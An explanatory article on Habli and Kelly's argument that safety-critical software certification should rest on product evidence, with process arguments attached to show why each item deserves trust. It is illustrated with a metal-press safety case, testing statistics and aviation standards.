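# Tim Kelly and Ibrahim Habli on process and product evidence in certification arguments

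## What Habli and Kelly proposed, and the problem it answers

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the code that helps to fly an airliner or shuts down a nuclear reactor. A regulator or customer normally has to approve such a system before it enters service. Engineers call this approval certification, and the developer has to supply the evidence for it. In 2006 Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly published *Process and Product Certification Arguments*, a paper about the roles that different kinds of evidence should play. They argued that the claim that a system is safe should rest on product evidence, meaning evidence about the software itself, such as test results, analyses and proofs. Process evidence concerns the competence, tools, methods and record keeping of the people who developed and checked the software. Habli and Kelly wanted developers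 to present it in "highly directed process arguments", each explaining why a particular item of product evidence deserves trust.

Suppose a test report shows that an industrial press halts when its controls jam. The report supports a claim about the press. Other questions are about the process, such as whether the testers were competent and whether they tested the version of the code that shipped. The answers matter to the safety of the press because they affect how far anyone can rely on the report.

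Habli and Kelly had in mind a division of labour between process and product evidence, although the paper's subtitle, "Getting the Balance Right", may suggest that more of one can make up for less of the other. Even an excellent audit of the developer's record keeping cannot make up for a hazard that nobody tested, and many extra test results are little help if nobody can say which version of the code produced them.

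Kelly, a specialist in safety cases at the University of York, had set out a diagram notation for safety arguments in a 1998 doctoral thesis. Habli, a researcher in York's High Integrity Systems Engineering group, also worked at the university's Rolls-Royce technology centre. The paper came from a workshop on certifying embedded systems (computers built into larger machines), held in San Jose on 4 April 2006, and appeared that October in *ACM SIGBED Review*. Hatcliff, Lee and Sokolsky (2006) introduced the collected papers in *Special Issues on Workshop on Innovative Techniques for Certification of Embedded Systems*, and reported that many experts thought traditional certification was reaching its limits as software grew more complex.

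### Two routes to approval

Certification at the time was usually process-based, meaning that the developer showed it had carried out the development and checking activities that a standard prescribes. Under DO-178B, the 1992 standard for airborne software, for example, engineers give each piece of software a level according to how serious its failure would be for the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how independent the people who check them must be. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has a similar scheme with four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs). The more a system has to reduce risk, the higher its SIL and the more rigorous its development methods must be. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly observed that developers showed software to be fit for use mainly by appealing to such standards,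 supported by test results and similar evidence.

In *Can Certification Be Made More Scientific?*, an invited talk at the San Jose workshop, Rushby (2006) noted that prescriptive standards work well in fields that change slowly, because committees can write the lessons of past projects into the next edition, but less well for novel problems and methods. In 2007, Habli and Kelly made a related complaint about airborne software. They complained that developers have to justify any departure from the prescribed methods, so the norm is to follow those methods regardless of what the particular software needs to do to be safe.

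UK Defence Standard 00-56 instead requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer identifies the hazards, states what the system must do about each of them, and chooses evidence to match. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, described a marked shift in this direction in Europe, where regulators were making developers and operators responsible for arguing that their own systems were safe. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before approval, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, expected certification authorities to look for fallacious reasoning and for evidence against the claim, which is more demanding than auditing compliance with a list.

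The 2004 issue of the 00-56 standard still asked for process evidence in a safety case, along with product evidence, but it ranked "direct" evidence from analysis, review and demonstration above evidence of good practice. Habli and Kelly disliked this ranking. They argued in 2007 that whether evidence is direct depends on the claim it supports, so testers' qualifications are direct evidence for a claim that the team tested competently.

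### The failure rates that software has to meet

Safety engineers usually set their targets as numbers. The integrity of a safety function is how rarely it fails, and IEC 61508 ties each SIL to a range of failure rates. For functions in continuous use, SIL 1 means between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4 at 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸, which is less than one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours. (A separate scale covers functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. The 2010 article prints the inequalities of that scale the wrong way round. At SIL 4 the function may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ each time the system calls on it.)

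Civil aviation works to a similar figure, 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flying hour for the most critical software. Rushby's simple reconstruction of this figure assumes a fleet that flies 10⁷ hours in its lifetime and should lose no aircraft. If each of ten subsystems has ten ways of causing a catastrophe, each of the hundred ways gets a budget of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Assurance is justified confidence that a claim is true, which makes it different from integrity. Two programs might each fail about once in a million hours, one after years of testing and the other finished this morning. They have the same integrity, but only the first has a record that gives anyone grounds for stating it. Habli and colleagues relate integrity to chance in the world (aleatoric uncertainty) and assurance to the limits of what people know (epistemic uncertainty). Safety engineers have to meet an integrity target,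 but for software they can mostly offer only assurance.

### Why testing cannot supply the number

Hardware failure rates are fairly easy to establish, because components corrode and wear out at rates that engineers can measure and industry databases record. Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, pointed out that its faults are design faults, present from the first day. A fault stays hidden until the surrounding system supplies the inputs that trigger it. Because those inputs vary, failures appear random to an observer, and it makes sense to speak of a failure rate for software.

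Showing by testing that software has a low failure rate can take a long time. If software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than λ, testers need a failure-free run long enough that software failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ hours.

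At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a system runs for an average of 10⁹ hours, or about 114,155 years, before it fails. Butler and Finelli calculated this figure for ten copies of a system ten times more reliable, running side by side until one failed. The 95% claim requires about three times as long without a failure. The tables in IEC 61508 contain the same calculations, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces them. The last column below converts the hours in those tables into years on one machine.

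| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | about 342,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ | about 34,200 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ | about 3,420 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ | about 342 |

(The hours are those needed to show the stricter end of each range. The looser end takes a tenth as long.)

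Even a thousand machines running in parallel would need 342 years to reach the top row. The count goes back to zero if the software fails, or if anyone changes it and cannot show that the earlier hours still apply.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics to work out what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run without failure. After any failure-free period, such an observer should give the program an even chance of lasting as long again. For even odds of another 10⁹ hours, the observer must already have seen 10⁹. Anyone who tests a program for a thousand hours and concludes that it will run for a million must be relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

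Two ways round this fail. One is to find bugs, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. But testing finds the frequent faults first, so each further gain takes more testing. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, then two of them fail together only about three times in a million million. That figure depends on independence, and Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would allow. Showing that coincident failures are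 rare enough in a particular system requires a test as long as the original one.

Habli and colleagues put the lowest failure rate that testing can show before release at 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour, and Rushby also gave about 10⁻⁴ as the limit of statistical testing. The formula makes this plausible, since showing 10⁻⁴ takes some 30,000 failure-free hours, or six weeks on thirty machines. The limit is a practical one. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that people kept crediting them with a fixed numerical limit, when they had shown how much testing a given claim needs. They added that faster computers now allow much more simulated testing, but the doubt then shifts to whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers are right.

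Some engineers think even the modest numbers overstate how reliable software is. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run perfectly for 35,040 hours, enough to claim better than 10⁻⁴ by the formula above, and then failed on 29 February 2020. The objection is fair against anyone who applies the formula without asking whether the test conditions cover those the software will meet. It also further weakens the case for using testing to support a claim of 10⁻⁹.

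The committees that wrote the standards knew most of this. They could not ask developers for a demonstration that nobody could give, so they asked for good practice instead, and more of it for more critical software. Rushby summed up the attitude: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried."

### What a good method leaves open

Habli and Kelly object to stopping there, because good tools, techniques and methods do not by themselves establish a failure rate. Habli and colleagues describe a large inductive gap between "the team followed the SIL 4 process" and "this function fails less than once in a hundred million hours", and a certificate of compliance contains no argument for crossing it. According to DO-178B, developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software", and Daniels and Tudor show that its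 successor, DO-178C, keeps the warning. IEC 61508 attaches both a failure rate and a set of methods to the same SIL, which makes it easier to assume that a team that has used the methods has achieved the rate.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated how far a development method's track record could close the gap. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a method and sees it succeed on n projects out of n, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n+1)/(n+2). Ten successes in a row give 11/12, which leaves one chance in twelve that the eleventh product misses its target. Even this figure is generous, since it assumes that the projects are alike and that somebody could tell whether each of the ten had really met an ultra-high target. They concluded that a development method alone can support only modest claims. Eighteen years later, they found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508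 still did not agree on what a developer may claim about a system from having followed the practices for its SIL.

There is also a practical complaint about prescriptive standards. The engineer responsible for a whole aircraft or weapon gives the software a requirement, such as not causing a missile to launch early, and attaches a failure rate. Under a prescriptive standard, the engineer gets back confirmation that the programmers followed the process for that level. Habli and colleagues thought this might comfort a regulator but had little bearing on the safety of the system. An argument from product evidence at least deals with the requirement itself. It lists the ways the software could cause an early launch and the tests and analyses that address each one.

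Habli and colleagues acknowledge that such an argument does not produce the missing number either, and that in most cases the software engineer will still be unable to confirm that the software meets the required rate. The engineer can instead argue for a degree of confidence that matches how demanding the rate is. Habli and colleagues accept that judging this match will always be subjective, but they argue that compliance with a standard also involves a subjective judgement, which a committee made in advance about software it had never seen. A written argument lets both the developer and the assessor examine the judgement and disagree about it.

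Product evidence also has a weakness, because test results and proofs depend on the people and tools that produce them. A test team can misread a requirement, an automated prover can contain a bug, and a flawless proof can be about a mathematical model that does not match the running code. An assessor therefore needs reasons to trust even a clean test report. Evidence of a rigorous process provides such reasons, although it does not guarantee a failure rate.

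## Building the argument step by step

In 2007 Habli and Kelly applied their method to a small example, a sheet-metal press. An operator works the controls, and a small industrial computer determines when the press closes, halts or opens. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues had already used the press to illustrate a product argument in *Combining Software Evidence*. Habli and Kelly kept that argument and added the process arguments it lacked.

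### Derive requirements from the hazards

The work begins with the ways the whole machine can hurt someone. As Habli and colleagues describe it, engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely and severe each one is, define what must happen to reduce the risk, and divide the resulting requirements between hardware and software. They keep a hazard log and update it as the design changes and operating data comes in. For the press, the log would include a hand trapped because the controller gave a wrong command.

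The software requirements then have to describe the failures that could lead to the hazard. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver and colleagues sort such failures into five kinds: the software does not act, acts when it should not, acts too early, acts too late, or produces a wrong value. An engineer applying this list to the press would ask what happens if the controller misses the release of a button, closes the press without a command, or aborts too late to stop it.

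Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, warn that a general requirement for correct software can miss the failure that matters. The US Food and Drug Administration has received reports of "key bounce" in infusion pumps, where the software reads one keystroke as several. If someone keyed in 10 mL per hour, the pump could record 100. It would still pass a test of whether it delivers the rate it has recorded.

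### Break the top claim into claims about behaviour

Developers often draw the argument in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the diagram notation from Kelly's thesis. ACWG's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) is now its reference definition. Each claim, or "goal", goes in a rectangle. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how the claims below support the claim above, and a circle holds an item of evidence, or "solution". Rounded boxes give context, such as the list of known hazards. A diamond under a claim means that its support is still missing.

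The top claim for the press is that the control logic is free of faults. Two strategies support it. One is to show that the control system meets all its safety requirements, and the other is to show that the known software hazards are absent. Between them they lead to five claims about behaviour:

- If the controls jam on, the press halts.
- If the operator releases the controls before the press passes its point of no return, the press aborts.
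- If any single component fails, the control system halts the press and sounds a klaxon.
- After the point of no return, the press opens unintentionally only if a component has failed.
- The press closes unintentionally only if a component has failed.

The five lower claims do not fully support the top claim, since a controller could satisfy all five and still contain faults nobody had thought of. It would be easier to defend a claim that the logic does not contribute to any identified hazard.

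Some of the five claims need more detail before anyone can check them. The claim about released controls, for example, becomes a claim that the controller's "abort" rule responds when the button signal goes false. This kind of translation can lose the original intention, as Hawkins and colleagues show with the 1993 crash of Lufthansa flight 2904 at Warsaw, which killed two people. The designers of the Airbus A320 rightly required that its spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after landing, should not deploy in the air. In simplified terms, the software treated the aircraft as being on the ground if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons. For the spoilers alone, it also accepted wheels turning faster than 72 knots as evidence of landing. The aircraft touched down tilted to one side, with weight on one landing gear, and the runway was so wet that the wheel slid instead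 of spinning up. The software met its specification, but neither braking system came on when the pilots needed it.

The press has a similar gap. If a button sticks when the operator lets go, the signal stays true and the abort never starts. The claim about jammed controls covers this case, which is a reason to read the five claims together.

The design can also create hazards. A Boeing 777 that left Perth in 2005 had an accelerometer that had failed about four years earlier. The software had been ignoring it, but no longer recognised the fault after a restart. When the back-up accelerometer also failed, the software used the first one again, and the crew faced false indications and dangerous autopilot activity. Engineers therefore need to repeat the hazard analysis as the design develops. Hawkins and colleagues found that the main software standards discuss this part of the work least.

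### Support each claim with dissimilar evidence

Evidence from black-box testing and state machine analysis supports the claim that the press halts if its controls jam. In black-box testing, testers operate the controls and watch the result without relying on knowledge of the code. In state machine analysis, engineers model the controller as a set of states, such as "closing" and "halted", with rules for moving between them. They then check that a button signal that stays on triggers the rule for a failure.

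Weaver and colleagues distinguish two ways several items can support one claim. In linked support, each item covers a different part of the claim, so the claim fails if any item is missing. The five claims about the press support the top claim this way. In convergent support, each item supports the whole claim by itself, as the tests and the state machine analysis do for the claim about jammed controls. A reviewer needs to know which kind a diagram shows, because a second convergent item can make up for some weakness in the first, but strong evidence about jammed controls doesn't show that the press won't close by itself.

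A second item of evidence adds most when it rests on a different theory from the first. Weaver and colleagues call this conceptual independence. Testing and static analysis are conceptually independent because only testing involves running the program. Running tests on a desktop computer and again on the real controller gives only mechanistic independence, since both apply the same theory by different means. Weaver and colleagues rank conceptual independence higher and recommend at least two independent items of evidence for every safety-critical claim. They prefer this rule to safety integrity levels (SILs) because it is simpler and easier to explain.

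Rob Weaver, who led that work, set out three tests for evidence in a 2003 doctoral thesis:

- **Relevance:** does the evidence bear directly on the requirement and cover enough of it?
- **Independence:** do the items reach their results by different routes?
- **Trustworthiness:** did competent people produce the evidence with sound tools and methods?

Coverage needs particular care because two analyses that each cover half of a claim may not cover all of it together. If a program depends on four resources, for example, both analyses may have examined the same two.

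### Ask why each item deserves trust

The tests and the state machine analysis of the press easily meet Weaver's first two criteria. For the third, an assessor has to look at the people, tools and methods behind the results. Some mistakes in producing the results make the evidence worthless. If testers ran the wrong version of the code, for example, Weaver and colleagues would give the results an assurance level of zero.

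Developers may mistakenly rely on a general claim about quality, as in an example that Habli and Kelly drew. The example supports the claim that a system is acceptably safe with claims that its requirements are valid, satisfied and traceable. Alongside these, it adds a claim that the development process complies with ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, or with CMMI, a model for grading how mature an organisation's processes are. Compliance gives an assessor some confidence that the documents are consistent and that the team controls its versions, but little reason to think that the tests of the jammed controls were any good.

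A reviewer can spot the fault in the diagram because no line runs from the process claim to a particular test or analysis. The reviewer can also ask which item of evidence would become less credible if the company lost its certificate, and whether the claim could move unchanged into the safety case for another of the company's products. If nobody can name an item, or the claim would fit any product equally well, the claim does not serve the purpose that Habli and Kelly intend for process evidence. The developer can still use the certificate lower in the argument to support a claim about version control, if the auditors looked at the team that built the press.

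Habli and Kelly argue that evidence is direct only relative to a claim. They found support for this in SW01, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's rules for air traffic software. Under SW01, evidence that the safety requirements are detailed and clear enough to build from is direct, and this evidence concerns how well people wrote them. Weaver and colleagues had instead put staff competence and version control in a separate category of "backing" evidence, which is used to show that the direct evidence is sound. The records serve the same purpose under either label, but Habli and Kelly's version gives the reviewer a single rule that both tests and process records must bear directly on the claim above them. An ISO 9001 certificate, for example, does not bear directly on a claim that the testers were competent.

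### Attach a process argument to each item

Habli and Kelly connect process evidence to the product argument using an extension of GSN called the away goal, a claim that appears in one part of a safety case while the argument for it sits in another part, or module. For example, they place the claim that the black-box testing is trustworthy next to the black-box results on the press diagram, with the name of the module that contains the argument. A reader can follow the main argument without reading staff records, and can turn to the module when the test results matter.

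The modules for the two items cover similar ground:

| Subject | Black-box tests | State machine analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People | The testers are qualified and independent of the design team | The analysts are competent in the mathematics |
| Method | The test cases cover all the safety requirements, and the team analysed the results | The model accurately represents the system |
| Tools and platform | The tests ran on the final code and on the target machine | The analysis tool meets its own operational requirements |
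| Traceability | The configuration management process is trustworthy | The configuration management process is trustworthy |

Configuration management means tracking which versions of documents and programs belong together. Both modules refer to a third module for the argument about it, so the developer writes that argument only once.

The list of identified hazards also gets an away goal. One of the two strategies for the press depends on that list, and a critic could undermine the strategy by naming a hazard the engineers overlooked. The developer defends against this by arguing that the engineers searched for hazards competently.

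The weakest entry in the table concerns the accuracy of the model. Habli and Kelly support the claim that the model is accurate with the adequacy of the notation and the clarity of the accompanying text. These make mistakes easier to notice but don't show that the model matches the code. An assessor could reasonably ask for stronger evidence, such as results from running model-based tests on the controller.

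### Look for weaknesses that the items share

Two items of evidence support a claim better than one if a single mistake is unlikely to undermine both. Testing and state machine analysis rest on different theories, but the same engineer might do both and misread the same requirement each time. Weaver and colleagues mention a case in which two analyses rely on the same incorrect map of the paths through a program. Habli and Kelly therefore add an away goal to the strategy of using diverse evidence. This goal states that the items are diverse and share no cause of failure in either the product or the process. To support it, a developer might show that different people worked in different verification environments.

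Assessors should not accept this claim too readily. In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby (2007) observed that standards require more evidence at higher levels, generally on the assumption that diverse methods fail independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment had already contradicted that assumption for separately written versions of a program, and Rushby also doubted that it held for evidence.

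The same suspicion applies to the press argument. Both process arguments rely on the configuration management module. If the team lost track of the current version, the testers and analysts could both work on the same old one. Their results would then agree, but they would describe software that is not in the press. Both items also depend on the same list of hazards. A developer cannot remove every shared dependency, but can identify the shared modules and give them the strongest support.

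### Spend the effort where it matters

A full process argument for every test and analysis would make a safety case very long. Sharing modules saves some of the work, though it carries the risk just described. Habli and Kelly also allow developers to attach one process argument to a whole strategy instead of to each item under it. Developers can then write out in full only the high-priority arguments, where a hidden assumption about the process could seriously weaken confidence. For the press, they would probably give more detail on the evidence about trapped hands than on the evidence that the klaxon sounds.

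Weaver and colleagues recommend building the argument during design, so that the team knows which tests and analyses it needs before it pays for them. They also suggest recording successful arguments as patterns for others to reuse. Habli and colleagues warn that developers may treat a published example as the preferred way to comply, which would bring back the habit of following prescribed steps.

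### Set the rigour of the process

The steps so far don't settle how well qualified the testers must be or how thorough the review must be. Under IEC 61508, both depend on the SIL. Habli and colleagues instead derive them from the product argument. The more confidence an item of evidence must provide, the more rigorous the process behind it must be.

They illustrate this with the software of a long-range air-to-air missile, which must not cause an early launch. The integrity requirement is 2 × 10⁻⁸. A component called an interlock handler could cause such a launch, so the design includes two different versions of it. Having two lowers the product's expected failure rate, so each handler can meet a less demanding target than the original. Habli and colleagues give no revised figure because they regard a precise value as problematic.

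A calculation that is not in the article illustrates how much less testing is needed if the two handlers are independent. Suppose that 2 × 10⁻⁸ is the probability of failure per demand, meaning each time the system calls on the interlock, and that an early launch happens only if both handlers fail. If each fails with probability p, independently of the other, both fail with probability p². For p² to equal 2 × 10⁻⁸, p must be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Testers could support that figure for each handler with 95% confidence after about 21,000 trials without a failure, compared with 150 million for the original requirement.

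Now suppose that the handlers share a fault, perhaps a misread requirement, that makes both fail with probability 10⁻⁶. That probability alone is fifty times the target. Making either handler more reliable in other respects would not help, and 21,000 trials of each would probably not reveal the fault. Habli and colleagues argue, without using numbers, that the second handler does not have the required effect if the developer cannot support the claim on which the two-handler strategy depends. The evidence for independence therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the tests of either handler.

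Testing and state machine analysis increase what people know about each handler, whereas adding a second handler changes how often the system fails. The argument therefore moves here from integrity to assurance. The developer has to judge whether the assurance is enough for the target and set the rigour of the testing and analysis to match. Even without an exact figure, the developer knows that each handler has an easier target than a single handler would have had, so the evidence for each can be somewhat less demanding. Developers may still use the methods in DO-178B or IEC 61508, but they have to justify them by the evidence those methods produce.

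Hawkins and colleagues later made this a general principle. They had identified four principles behind the main software safety standards: requirements should address the software's contribution to hazards, developers should preserve the intent of those requirements as they add detail, the software should satisfy them, and developers should find and deal with any other hazardous behaviour. They number the further principle "4+1" because it applies to all the others. It states that the confidence achieved should match the software's contribution to system risk.

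The primary flight computer on the Boeing 777 is the only means of controlling the aircraft in pitch, roll and yaw, so its developers aimed for the highest level of assurance, with triple redundancy and evidence that included mathematical proofs. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, by contrast, has a computerised system to protect the reactor and a separate hard-wired one. The engineers judged the two independent enough to share the risk, so they could accept less confidence in the software than if it had protected the reactor alone.

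## Judging how much weight process evidence can carry

Following IEC 61508 to SIL 4, or DO-178B to its highest level, gives an assessor more reason to trust the software's test results and proofs. But it doesn't close the inductive gap that Habli and colleagues describe between this evidence and the failure rate that a safety function has to meet.

Kelly and Habli call the gap between premises and conclusion inductive because the conclusion can be false even when every premise is true. Confidence in a claim depends on both how sure the assessor is of the premises and how strongly they support the claim. A flawless audit of the process makes the assessor surer of the premises but doesn't make them support the claim more strongly.

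### Whether higher levels bring fewer failures

Schemes of levels make sense only if the processes for the higher levels tend to produce software that fails less often. Habli and colleagues quote two engineers who doubted this. Felix Redmill wrote in 2000 that the processes for each SIL came from value judgements, and that following them carefully does not necessarily achieve the SIL. A year later John McDermid went further, saying that his evidence, though not conclusive, did not support the assumption that higher levels bring lower failure rates.

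The numbers in DO-178B show why the assumption needs defending. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives the failure rates regulators associate with each category of failure and the number of objectives developers must meet.

| Level | Category of failure | Tolerable rate per flying hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
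| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| D | Minor | – | 28 |

The tolerable failure rate is a hundred times lower at Level A than at Level B. Level A adds one objective and has stricter rules on independent checking, but nobody has shown that these changes make software a hundred times less likely to fail.

One published comparison seems to show that the stricter process at Level A makes no difference. German's *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003) summarised what analysts found when they examined the code of military aircraft without running it. Anomaly rates ranged from one in every two lines, in the worst C program, to one in 250 lines in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for this kind of analysis. German reported no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concluded that the extra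 testing at Level A does little to find the serious defects that remain.

The data cannot support that conclusion. Dewi Daniels led one of the teams that did the analysis, in about 1996. In the mailing-list discussion *Thorough Test Suite?*, Daniels (2019) recalled that most of the code had not yet been through DO-178B verification. The analysts were working in parallel with the developers, and they counted everything from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes. In a follow-up message, he acknowledged that some of the software might have been fully verified, but not the majority. Comparing Level A with Level B at that stage therefore cannot show how much difference the verification makes.

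Daniels had analysed the worst C program himself. A supplier new to safety-critical work had given it to a single contractor. The engineer overseeing certification rejected it, so in that instance the certification process kept bad code off the aircraft.

Even clean data on those two levels would have tested very little, because the levels differ mainly in one demanding rule about how thoroughly tests must exercise the code's branches and conditions. German also found that only about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications, so a total count is a poor measure of dangerous failures. A comparison of Level A with Level D would be more informative, but Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, knew of no public figures on the defect rate at any level. He proposed an experiment in which one team would verify some open-source software to Level D, while another would verify the same software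 to Level C and then do the extra work for B and A. Researchers could then compare the defects found with the effort spent.

Computer security provides a clearer case in which approval did not track quality. Microsoft spent millions of dollars having Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating secure products. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities before it was evaluated, according to the National Research Council. The evaluators had concentrated on documents and security features, while many vulnerabilities came from coding errors elsewhere. But Microsoft had also changed its process for the later version, adding threat analysis and tools that search code for errors. The comparison therefore counts against that form of evaluation and slightly in favour of process aimed at a known weakness, though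 it covers only two releases.

Where demanding standards are associated with better software, the prescribed steps may not be the cause. Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, suggests that companies with the strictest processes attract and reward meticulous, risk-averse people. If so, an assessor can learn something about a company from its certificate, but another company could not produce equally good software by copying the paperwork.

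### The record of airline software

The safety record of airliners is the best argument for process standards. Rushby reported in 2011 that investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Daniels reported the same in 2014, when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service.

Rushby thought DO-178B deserved some of the credit because its rules came from experience and people applied them diligently. He gave the rest to the industry around it. Investigators study every accident and incident, and their findings inform the next edition of the rules. New generations of aircraft arrive only every ten or twenty years, which gives committees time to keep up. A few experienced companies build most of the systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on approved engineers whom the manufacturers employ. Rushby conceded that this could look like a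 conflict of interest, but these engineers know the software well and follow it throughout development.

A company that adopts DO-178B without these surrounding conditions cannot rely on the record as evidence for its own software. Rushby was already worried that manufacturers were outsourcing software to firms with no tradition of safety work and supervising them less closely than before.

The record changed when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a flight-control function called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The code did what its requirements specified. The fault was in requirements that let MCAS act on a single sensor, and in the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and counter its actions.

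Earlier failures had followed the same pattern. Rushby found that essentially all flight software failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. Jackson cites Donald MacKenzie's study of fatal accidents attributed to software, in which coding errors were a cause in only 3% of cases.

Compliance with DO-178B is therefore good evidence that code matches its software requirements, which is what most of the standard's objectives cover, but much weaker evidence that those requirements are safe. Rushby located the weak point in the step from the safety analysis of the whole aircraft to the requirements for its software. For the metal press, a similar process would give an assessor reason to believe that the abort rule works as written, but little reason to believe that anyone had thought about a stuck button.

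### A probability that the software has no faults

Most of what a developer does under DO-178B concerns correctness, but the safety target is a failure rate. Rushby connects the two using an approach proposed by Littlewood, Strigini and others. Good development and checking can make an assessor more confident that the software contains no fault that could cause a safety failure. Rushby calls such software perfect. He judges perfection against what the requirements should have been, so MCAS was imperfect even though its code matched its requirements.

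If the software has no such fault, it never fails dangerously. The only contribution to the risk comes from the possibility that it is faulty:

P(failure on a demand) = P(faulty) × P(failure on a demand, if faulty)

Suppose an assessor gives the software for an emergency shutdown a 1% chance of being faulty, and believes that faulty software would fail once in a thousand demands. The probability of failure is then 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵ per demand. Testers could support the one-in-a-thousand figure at 95% confidence with about 3,000 failure-free trials, but they would need about 300,000 to support 10⁻⁵ by testing alone. The evidence for the 1% must therefore be strong enough to justify omitting the other 297,000 trials.

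The result is an average over two very different situations. Consider a million demands. Software that really failed once in every 100,000 demands would fail about ten times and would almost certainly fail at least once. In the assessor's example there is a 99% chance of no failures at all and a 1% chance of about a thousand, because every copy of the program carries the same fault. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, make use of this feature. If p is the probability that the software is fault-free and q the probability that faulty software fails on a demand, the chance of surviving n demands is

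p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The chance never falls below p, however large n becomes. This lower bound suits a target such as no catastrophic failure in the lifetime of a whole fleet, which testing alone cannot demonstrate.

According to Rushby, industries already use the formula implicitly, but each relies on only one of its two probabilities. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is faulty and require enough testing to show that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. Aviation regulators assume that faulty software will fail, and rely entirely on the probability that it has no faults. If DO-178B achieved a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ this way, the chance of a fault in Level A software would have to be about one in a billion. Rushby did not believe this, because software had been involved in several incidents after far fewer than a billion flying hours, which suggested a failure rate of 10⁻⁷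 or worse. Allowing for the heavy testing that aircraft also undergo, he estimated that Level A might keep the chance of a fault below about one in ten thousand.

An assessor who wants to use 1% has to support it, most obviously with a track record. By the rule for predicting another success after n successes in n trials, the record would need 98 comparable projects with no faulty products. Someone would also have to know that those 98 products were free of faults. Service experience can help, since software that fails once in a thousand demands has less than a 1% chance of handling 5,000 without a failure. Rarer faults could stay hidden for much longer.

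Rushby and colleagues also suggest asking certifiers directly. A certifier might estimate how many of 100 systems that had met a particular group of objectives could ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. The answer is still an opinion, but others can compare it with their own and with what happens later. Rushby and colleagues acknowledge that both methods have weaknesses and propose research into whether the numbers work.

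Neither method shows that the new product resembles the old ones. The assessor needs evidence about this project to show that, such as who reviewed the requirements, what they found, and whether the design is as simple as the earlier ones. Faults found during final checking should lower the assessor's confidence, even if the team fixes them. Rushby and colleagues note that assessors do not expect to find any at that stage, and finding some casts serious doubt on the development process. The assessor should also check that the two numbers do not rest on the same mistake, such as a faulty requirement.

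Experience in service can then strengthen the case. A new aircraft might make a thousand test flights, whereas a successful type makes tens or hundreds of millions of flights in its lifetime. Rushby and colleagues propose that certifiers initially need only enough confidence to cover a small fleet for perhaps six months. If nothing goes wrong, that record supports the next six months with a larger fleet. A clean record alone gives only about even odds of going equally long again without failure, and in Rushby's *Explaining Certification* assurance supplies the additional information. The method still exposes early passengers to faults that appear only in unusual conditions. The 737 MAX had been in service for about seventeen months before its first crash.

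### Whether the assessor can do without process evidence

Some critics would give process much less weight. In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010) compare how baby walkers and pacemakers are approved. A US standard for baby walkers specifies physical tests, including how much force tips the walker when it hits an obstacle and how far a child can lean before it falls over. Regulators can run these tests themselves and have little interest in how the manufacturer organises its work. For pacemaker software, they instead use generic standards about the development process.

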